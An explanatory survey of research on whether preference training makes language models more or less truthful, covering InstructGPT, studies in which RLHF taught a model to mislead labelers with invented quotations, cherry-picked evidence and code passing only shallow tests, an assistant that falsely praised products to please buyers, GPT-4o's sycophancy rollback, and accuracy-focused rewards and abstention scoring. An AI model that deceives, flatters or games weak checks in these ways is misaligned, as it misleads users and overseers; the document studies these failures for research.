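Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known evidence of gains in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained GPT-3 on demonstrations, then used PPO with a reward model trained on labelers' rankings of four to nine answers at a time. Labelers preferred the answers of the largest resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

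InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 on closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a text or answering questions about it, where the output should contain only information from the input. Labelers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's, averaged over models of different sizes.

The results on TruthfulQA are less clear. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results they call the improvements "small but significant" and note that the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at withholding an answer instead of confidently stating a falsehood.

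These figures compare InstructGPT with the original GPT-3, so they don't separate the effect of preferences from that of demonstrations, or show whether a model trained only on demonstrations would have invented even less. The closed-domain tasks also suit human feedback unusually well, because labelers have the source text and can see what the model added.

Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned the tastes of particular people, but it doesn't rule out blind spots that most people share.

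Instructions to labelers can also affect how confident a model sounds. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict this and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. This answer contains little that is false, but it is hardly more useful than a wrong one. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

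### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks where they knew which outputs were correct to test the effect of training.

The first was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The researchers reduced the four answer choices to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose an answer and argued for it. The researchers had first trained it to imitate existing answers and arguments, then trained it with PPO against one of two reward models. One was specific to the task and imitated people's judgments of such arguments. The other was general and learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers to their own questions.

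The second task was APPS, a set of programming problems. The problems have an average of 34 unit tests each, which run a program on a given input and check the result. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

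Thirty-five labelers from Upwork judged the answers to the QuALITY questions. All were native English speakers, and most said they were teachers, writers, editors or students. They could read the passage, had three minutes per question, and earned twice as much for a correct judgment. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Nobody judged the same question twice or knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

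Correctness barely improved, but approval rose. The table gives the results in percent, with the changes in percentage points:

| Result | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often labelers approved outputs | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of labelers' judgments that were wrong | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Share of wrong outputs that labelers approved | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

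For the last row, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

One can estimate from the first two rows where the extra approvals went. Approving a wrong output adds to both approvals and mistaken judgments, while approving a correct one adds to approvals and removes a mistake. If correctness didn't change at all, and approval rose by $a$ points and mistaken judgments by $m$ points, the share of outputs that were wrong but approved rose by

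$$\frac{a+m}{2} ,$$

and the share that were correct and approved changed by $(a-m)/2$. For the task-specific reward, these are +10.8 and −4.8 points, so labelers approved fewer correct answers as well as more wrong ones. For the general reward they are +8.4 and +1.0, and for programming about +14 and zero. Nearly all the net gain in approval therefore came from wrong outputs.

Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. Mistakes increased for 71% to 90% of the labelers, depending on the experiment, so a few easily misled people can't account for the result. Labelers didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on QuALITY and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers rewarded the model for being correct, it was correct more often and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

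On QuALITY, the model invented evidence both before and after training. The evidence it invented before training was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and labelers found the evidence it invented after training more convincing. In one case, the trained model argued that open-access journals would earn publishers more money and supported this with made-up quotations full of statistics. The labeler agreed, citing the statistics. The trained model also contradicted itself less often when it argued for a wrong answer, and it picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support its case.

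On APPS, the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test labelers wrote. One of these programs passed 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests and the untrained model's program passed 58.3%, yet labelers found the fault more easily in the untrained model's program. The researchers had rewarded something similar, since a program earned full reward for passing two easy tests. The experiment is good evidence that training with shallow checks produces programs suited to such checks, but its reward did not come from human preferences.

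The QuALITY labelers also had only three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read. Even before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two options, where random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The results therefore apply to people who must rely heavily on the model's argument because they don't have time to read the source.

### Objections to the experiment

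In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question whether Wen and colleagues' training was realistic. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made it easy for the model to exploit the reward. After correcting the problems in one of the three experiments and rerunning it, they found no support for the original claims.

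Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the other two experiments. They accept the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only whether the experiment they reran demonstrated it.

Wen's reply is available only through a commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. According to the commenter, Wen defended the set-up as realistic and cited two papers, which did not persuade the commenter. Another commenter asked an AI model to examine the code. The model's output indicated that the code had cut off some inputs, but the commenter hadn't verified this. If the model being trained was missing part of the passage, it would often have been unable to find the right answer, and arguing better would have been the easiest way to raise its reward.

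People approved more wrong answers after training. Even if the critics are right about bugs in the training code, that finding holds, because labelers judged the finished outputs. But the bugs would make it uncertain whether ordinary preference training would produce answers like those.

WebGPT's labelers had a better chance of catching errors than the labelers on QuALITY. They had about ten minutes per comparison and read a few short quotations instead of a long passage. The browser accepted a quotation only if the text was on the page, so WebGPT could not invent one as the QuALITY model did. But WebGPT could still select passages that supported a wrong answer, and the labeler's screen would not show what it had left out.

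WebGPT also had more scope to improve its answers by making them more accurate. It was 25 times as large as Wen and colleagues' Llama 2 model, and it could search again if its first source was poor. The increase in wrong approvals on QuALITY is therefore not an estimate for WebGPT. The more relevant finding is that people can accept selected evidence when they have the full source but not enough time to read it.

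### Preferences of users who can't check

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case where users could not check what they were told. An AI assistant helped a user choose between three products in an online shop. The user saw only the prices, while the assistant might know each product's features. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted. They compared the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

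| What the assistant knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the three cases were equally common, the share of claims that matched the assistant's information fell from 71% to 44%, while the share of responses given the highest satisfaction rating rose to over 80%.

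To find out whether the model had become confused or had stopped caring about the truth, Liang and colleagues compared its claims with its beliefs. They asked it a multiple-choice question about each statement and took the probability $p$ it gave to "true" as its belief. With $y = 1$ when it claimed that the statement was true and $y = 0$ when it claimed the opposite, they defined a "Bullshit Index",

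$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)| ,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. The name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. A sincere model has an index near 0, and so does a consistent liar, whose claims are the reverse of its beliefs. A model that praises products whatever it believes has an index near 1. The index rose by 0.285 after training, which suggests that the model still had much of the information but reported it less faithfully.

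In this experiment, the assistant's instructions usually contained the relevant fact, so the multiple-choice question mainly tests whether the model could read a product record. This holds even if the probability the model gives an answer is not a belief in the ordinary sense.

The effects were smaller outside the shopping scenarios. Liang and colleagues used another language model to look for four kinds of misleading language, such as unverified claims and empty rhetoric, in 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant. Each kind increased by about 8% to 10% after training. This evidence is also weaker, because people who labeled the same kinds of text agreed with each other only slightly more often than expected by chance. The language model matched the majority of human labelers in 70% to 90% of cases.

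*Machine Bullshit* and the InstructGPT study seem to disagree about whether preference training makes models more truthful, but their evaluators had very different evidence. InstructGPT's labelers had the source text for closed-domain tasks, and the model made up less information after training. Wen and colleagues' labelers had the source but no time to read it, and correctness hardly changed while approval rose. In *Machine Bullshit*, users could see only prices, and false claims became much more common. The simple model of noticed errors predicts this pattern, but the pattern is only suggestive because the studies also used different models, rewards and measures of truth. A better test would be to train the same model several times, varying only how much evidence the labelers could see.

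Factual question answering with references lies between these cases. Labelers can see the evidence the system quotes, but usually not the rest of the page or the pages it rejected.

### A more confident tone

Preference training could also make answers more assertive, because labelers tend to rate assertive texts more highly. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that it does. They compared models from several developers and found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of preference data, was more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. Command 52B, a model from the company Cohere, was the least assertive for its quality. (Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.)

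The models differed in many ways besides preference training, and Hosking and colleagues did not compare any model before and after that training. Preference training can also make a model less assertive when developers tell labelers to reward caution, as InstructGPT's excessive hedging shows. Assertiveness therefore probably depends on the labelers' instructions as well as their own preferences.

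### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless of the facts. People who hold a false belief may prefer an answer that confirms it, so training on their preferences could encourage sycophancy.

Nakano and colleagues ran a small test of how the phrasing of a question affects WebGPT. They chose ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, and wrote a skeptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For the claim that carrots improve night vision, the skeptical question was whether they really could, the neutral one was whether they do, and the affirming one was how many carrots to eat to improve it.

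They counted an answer as inaccurate if they couldn't easily verify more than about a quarter of its central or specific claims. Across all three sizes of WebGPT, affirming questions tended to produce inaccurate answers more often than the other two kinds. But the models did not clearly endorse the false belief more often when the question assumed it. All three rejected the beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and this tendency was stronger in larger models.

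Nakano and colleagues call the evidence on accuracy suggestive, and 20 questions of each kind are too few to make it much stronger. For a single model, the difference between two phrasings would have a 95% margin of error of up to 31 percentage points either way, although using the same topics for each phrasing may narrow this. They also tested only models that used a reward model to pick the best answer, so the results don't show whether preferences caused the effect. A model that only imitated demonstrations might have reacted the same way.

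InstructGPT had a similar weakness. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe this helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues think such failures occurred because few of the training prompts had false premises. If so, the main problem was that labelers rarely had the chance to penalize agreement with the user, rather than that they rewarded it.

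Wen and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Sharma and others in which a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. But Sharma and colleagues tested whether the model could mislead people by explicitly instructing it to deceive them, so the test doesn't show whether preference training alone makes a model do this.

A clearer case comes from practice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the updated model was too eager to please users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's automated tests had looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the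 new model, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

The update combined several changes, so we can't easily tell how much the ratings contributed to the problem. The problem was flattery and excessive agreement, which is not the same as a measured increase in false statements. But the episode shows that a change can get favorable results from users even when its developer considers it harmful.

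### Selected evidence

In the QuALITY experiment, the trained model sometimes supported a wrong answer with carefully chosen fragments of the passage, the kind of selective quoting that WebGPT's and GopherCite's developers had predicted. Wen and colleagues found these examples by reading the arguments, and did not report how much more common they became with training.

*Machine Bullshit* measures something similar called paltering, or misleading people with statements that are literally true. One example is mentioning an investment fund's strong past returns but omitting its high risk. A cherry-picked quotation misleads in the same way. In the shopping scenarios, paltering increased by 57.8% after training, more than any of the other three kinds of misleading language.

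Liang and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value buyers got from their decisions. The coefficient for paltering went from −0.49 before training to −0.89 after it, while the one for unverified claims hardly changed (−0.58 before, −0.53 after). These figures may not reflect only the effect of the language, because an assistant has most reason to palter when the truth about a product is bad, and buyers may then end up with a poor product anyway.

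Neither experiment tested a system that gathers its own evidence from the web. Researchers could test one directly by asking it questions on which the published evidence is mixed and counting how often it quotes each side before and after preference training. If it increasingly quoted only the side that labelers found convincing, this would confirm the prediction, even if every quotation were genuine.

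References can also change how much readers believe. Nakano and colleagues warn that citations make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative, and that people already tend to trust automated systems too much. A model can therefore become more truthful and still leave people with more false beliefs. If training reduced the share of false claims from 20% to 15%, but readers came to believe 80% of the false claims instead of 50%, they would believe 12 false claims out of every 100 claims the model made, up from 10.

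## Training that scores accuracy separately

In ordinary preference training, a false claim lowers the reward only if a labeler notices it and cares more about it than about the answer's other qualities. Researchers have responded by giving accuracy its own reward. Some ask people to mark errors, while others use an automatic fact-checker or a list of correct answers.

### Marking errors instead of choosing answers

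Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, gave labelers a question, some passages and a model's answer. Labelers marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases, and facts that were wrong or that the passages couldn't verify. They also noted missing information. The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and combined them:

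$$R = 0.3\sum_i r_i \;+\; 0.5\sum_j f_j \;+\; 0.3\,k .$$

Here $r_i$ is +1 if phrase $i$ has no errors of the first kind and −1 otherwise, $f_j$ is defined the same way for factual errors in sentence $j$, and $k$ is a score for completeness. PPO received each reward at the end of the phrase or sentence it applied to, along with the usual penalty for drift.

One of their examples is an answer to whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. It begins with the false claim that boiling takes longer there, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature. A preference reward model might give the whole answer a single score of −0.35. The factual reward model subtracts 0.5 for the first sentence and adds 0.5 for the second, so training can discourage the false sentence without discouraging the true one.

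The reward models were trained on about 2,800 answers. Labelers took about six minutes to mark the errors in one answer, the same time they took to compare four answers to the same question. The factual reward model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, while a reward model trained on the comparisons predicted labelers' choices only 57.2% of the time.

After training, 81.6% of the policy's sentences passed the factual reward model, compared with 78.1% after ordinary preference training and 74.9% before either kind of training. Training had optimized this same score, which could inflate it, but labelers who marked errors on 200 test questions also found fewer in the new model's answers. The labelers judged the new model's answer better overall 30.5% of the time and the preference-trained model's 24.5% of the time, and called the rest ties. Counting each tie as half, the new model's preference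 rate was 53%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 58%. Training on the factual score improved accuracy without a clear change in preference.

When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the policy copied large parts of the passages and its answers became 76% longer. When they removed the factual reward, the policy answered directly but invented much more. The factual reward model also made many of its mistakes on sentences that heavily reworded a passage, which could teach a policy to copy its sources.

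### Preference pairs from a fact-checker

Human fact-checking is slow and expensive, so Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, replaced it with the automatic checker FActScore. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model wrote ten biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. Each answer's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. In every pair of answers to the same prompt, the higher-scoring one counted as preferred. The researchers used the resulting pairs, up to 13,320 of biographies and 13,500 of medical answers, for direct preference optimization (DPO).

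They tested the method on biographies of 59 other people. The table shows the average number of claims for versions of Llama 2:

| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Meta's chat version, trained on human preferences | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% |
| Fact-checker pairs | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| Pairs ranked by the model's own confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |

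Training on the fact-checker pairs cut errors by more than half compared with imitation training and produced more correct claims. The comparison with Meta's chat version is less fair, because Meta trained it for general conversation rather than biographies.

For the last row, Tian and colleagues turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and scored the claim by the fraction of answers that matched the most common one. This method needs no reference text, but a model that consistently repeats a misconception would give that misconception a high score.

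People also checked an older Llama model's answers against the relevant Wikipedia articles and counted the errors. By their count, training raised the share of correct claims on medical questions by 18 points, whereas FActScore showed a gain of 27. Some of the FActScore gain on these questions therefore came from satisfying the automated checker rather than from greater accuracy. For biographies, the two gains were almost equal. The study reports no preference rate, but GPT-4 rated the trained model less conversational than the imitation model on 77.5% of 40 questions.

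Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that training a model on more accurate answers can make it less accurate. Their 7-billion-parameter model wrote biographies in which 39.1% of claims were correct, or 55.4% when it could retrieve documents. They then trained it to prefer the biographies written with documents to those written without, and tested it without documents. Only 23.5% of its claims were correct, and it made 34.9 incorrect claims per biography, up from 22.0. They think such training teaches a model to state details it doesn't know. When they instead trained it to prefer the more accurate of the biographies it had written without documents, 41.6% of its claims were correct.

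FLAME applies this lesson to general requests. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model first identifies requests that call for facts. For those, a fact-checker picks the most and least accurate of the model's own answers as a training pair. Lin and colleagues discard the pair if the two answers differ too much in how well they follow the request. They also add separate pairs that reward following requests.

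FLAME raised FActScore by 5.6 points over the same kind of training without these steps. GPT-4 preferred FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time on 805 requests. If the requests were independent, the 90% interval would be about 48% to 54%, which would show equivalence within 5 points, at least by GPT-4's judgment.

The preferred answer in a pair can contain false sentences, and ordinary DPO makes them more likely along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by training only on the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences in the rejected one.

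### Scoring "I don't know"

After training, GopherCite declined a question when the reward score of its answer fell below a threshold. Training can also teach a model when to decline, depending on the score given to "I don't know".

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $p$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $q$ of being correct, its expected score is $q - p(1-q)$, so answering beats declining when

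$$q > \frac{p}{1+p} .$$

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. Without a penalty, any guess that could be right raises the expected score, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models keep guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search fails.

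"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of 67%.) It argues that the main benchmarks should adopt this scoring, since a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh many benchmarks that reward guessing.

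Models don't always follow such instructions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B declined fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. Rewording the prompt solved much of the problem. With 13 of 20 paraphrases, the model declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) built the 50% rule into training. It used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, five are wrong and one declines. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, the average is −3/8, so training reinforces declining. If five were correct and two wrong, the average would be +3/8, and training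 would discourage declining. The group's successes and failures so serve as an estimate of the model's confidence.

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| −1 for wrong answers and for declining | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
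| −1 for wrong answers, 0 for declining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Changing the score for declining from −1 to 0 reduced correct answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points. So about 16% of the answers lost were correct, well below the 50% above which guessing raises the expected score. Wei and colleagues' main results don't include a preference rate, but that omission matters less for short answers than for explanations.

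They also tried other scores for declining. If declining earns $a$ points and a wrong answer loses 1, answering has the higher expected score when confidence is above $(1+a)/2$. Scores of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 therefore set thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, and the trained models declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the questions. A score of 0 gave the best result on their main measure, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. This measure also gives declining 0 points, so it favors the model trained with that score. If declining were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with +0.5 would do slightly better (51.6 against 49.2).

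The penalty also depends on the grader being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that exact matching can mark a correct answer wrong because the reference list omits its wording. A model penalized for such answers could learn to decline questions it can answer.

### Rewards for long answers

A paragraph is rarely just correct or wrong, and a model can leave out a doubtful sentence instead of declining the whole question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used GRPO with the reward

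$$R = \frac{S}{C+1} \;+\; \lambda \ln(1+S) \;+\; \mu B ,$$

where $S$ of the answer's $C$ claims are supported. The first term is roughly precision, and the second rewards detail. $B$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the starting model's answer, and 0 if it doesn't.

A reward based on precision alone can favor omitting claims that are probably true. If the next claim has probability $q$ of being supported, adding it raises the precision term on average only when $q > S/(C+1)$. With 20 of 25 claims supported, this threshold is 77%. The detail term lowers it to 76% with $\lambda = 0.01$ and to 68% with $\lambda = 0.1$.

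But a model can also earn points for detail by adding facts that nobody asked for. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had little information about his work, and added a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term is meant to prevent this.

Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 7,000 artificial questions, 3,000 for imitation and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. The checker was VeriScore, which they sped up from about two minutes per answer to less than five seconds. The model learned to reason at length before answering. The table gives averages over six test sets, with preference rates against the starting model:

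| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version trained for precision and detail but not relevance has the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, yet the lowest preference rate. The researchers found that it added general facts of little relevance to the questions. They chose the version trained for precision and relevance as their main model.

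The checker's own errors are harder to detect because VeriScore supplied both the reward and the test score. It also did poorly in the earlier test on difficult research reports. Chen and colleagues used different language models inside VeriScore for training and testing, which reduces the risk that the policy exploited one model's quirks. But they acknowledge that the policy may still have adapted to the checking procedure, and they didn't have people check the results.

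Later work varies the reward and the source of evidence. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards coverage as well as truthfulness, using a checklist of facts prepared in advance instead of a live search. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also checks each sentence of the reasoning that leads to the answer. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) gives each question its own list of information that a good answer should contain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with Chen and colleagues' reward and with a simpler pass-or-fail reward that checks the answer against retrieved evidence.

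*KuaFu* (2026) reports a particularly large improvement on questions about long records of users' behavior. Its reward covers fabrication, omission, wrong dates or order, faulty reasoning, and completeness. On 1,000 questions, the share of answers with fabrications dropped from 33.5% to 4.5%, while completeness stayed at about 91.5%. A language model judged the answers, and human ratings showed a similar trend. These answers are easier to check than answers to ordinary factual questions because the reward model can read the full original record.

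### Why researchers still measure preference

Precision doesn't measure whether an answer is useful. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on fact-checker pairs. Its precision was 67.8%, almost the same as their main model's 68.1%, but its preference rate was only 37.8%, against 54.4% for the main model. Much of this gap probably came from the main model's relevance reward rather than the training method, since reinforcement learning for precision alone reached a preference rate of 43.5%.

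Conversely, people can prefer a model's answers even when they are less accurate. Chen and colleagues compared QwQ 32B, which was trained to reason before answering, with the ordinary model Qwen 2.5 32B. QwQ's answers won 68.0% of the time, but only 38.3% of their claims were supported, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5.

Chen and colleagues obtained these preference rates by having GPT-4o judge how well answers followed the request. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 the same way. Such models can detect that a list of facts about immigration law doesn't answer a question about a person, but their judgments can differ from people's. Of the studies that trained on separate accuracy signals and reported an overall preference rate, only Wu and colleagues' used human judges.

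### Helping labelers find errors

Developers can also keep relying on human judgment but help labelers notice more problems. A model can write a critique that lists an answer's faults with evidence, or two models can argue opposite sides while the labeler decides which is right. Nakano and colleagues suggested debate as a remedy for selective quotation.

Huang and colleagues tested something close to a critique by showing PhD-level specialists an AI agent's evidence. One round raised the specialists' accuracy by about 20 points, and the agent corrected them eight times as often as it misled them.

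This ratio depends on how reliable the assistant is. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training for approval made a model's arguments for wrong answers more convincing, and the same could happen to critiques if developers rewarded them for persuading labelers. Debate offers some protection if an opponent can find and point out missing evidence. Huang and colleagues tested judgments of single claims, so their result doesn't show how much assisted comparisons would improve a trained model.

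### Error rates that laboratories report

When a laboratory reports only accuracy, readers can't tell how often the model was wrong and how often it declined. In September 2025, OpenAI published all three rates for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, using results from its GPT-5 system card (the document that describes a model's tests and risks):

| Result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
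|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but made almost three times as many errors. Under the rule for scoring abstention, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher than o4-mini if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.04 points. With a penalty of 1 point, however, it scores −4 per 100 questions, less than a model that declines every question. It was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, so it should have declined more of them under that penalty.

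Kalai and colleagues don't say whether the models could search the web when they produced these results. They mention that some models get nearly 100% on simple tests such as SimpleQA, so the rates depend heavily on the model and perhaps on its tools. The rates are also for questions with a single right answer, and can't be converted into a number of false claims per paragraph.
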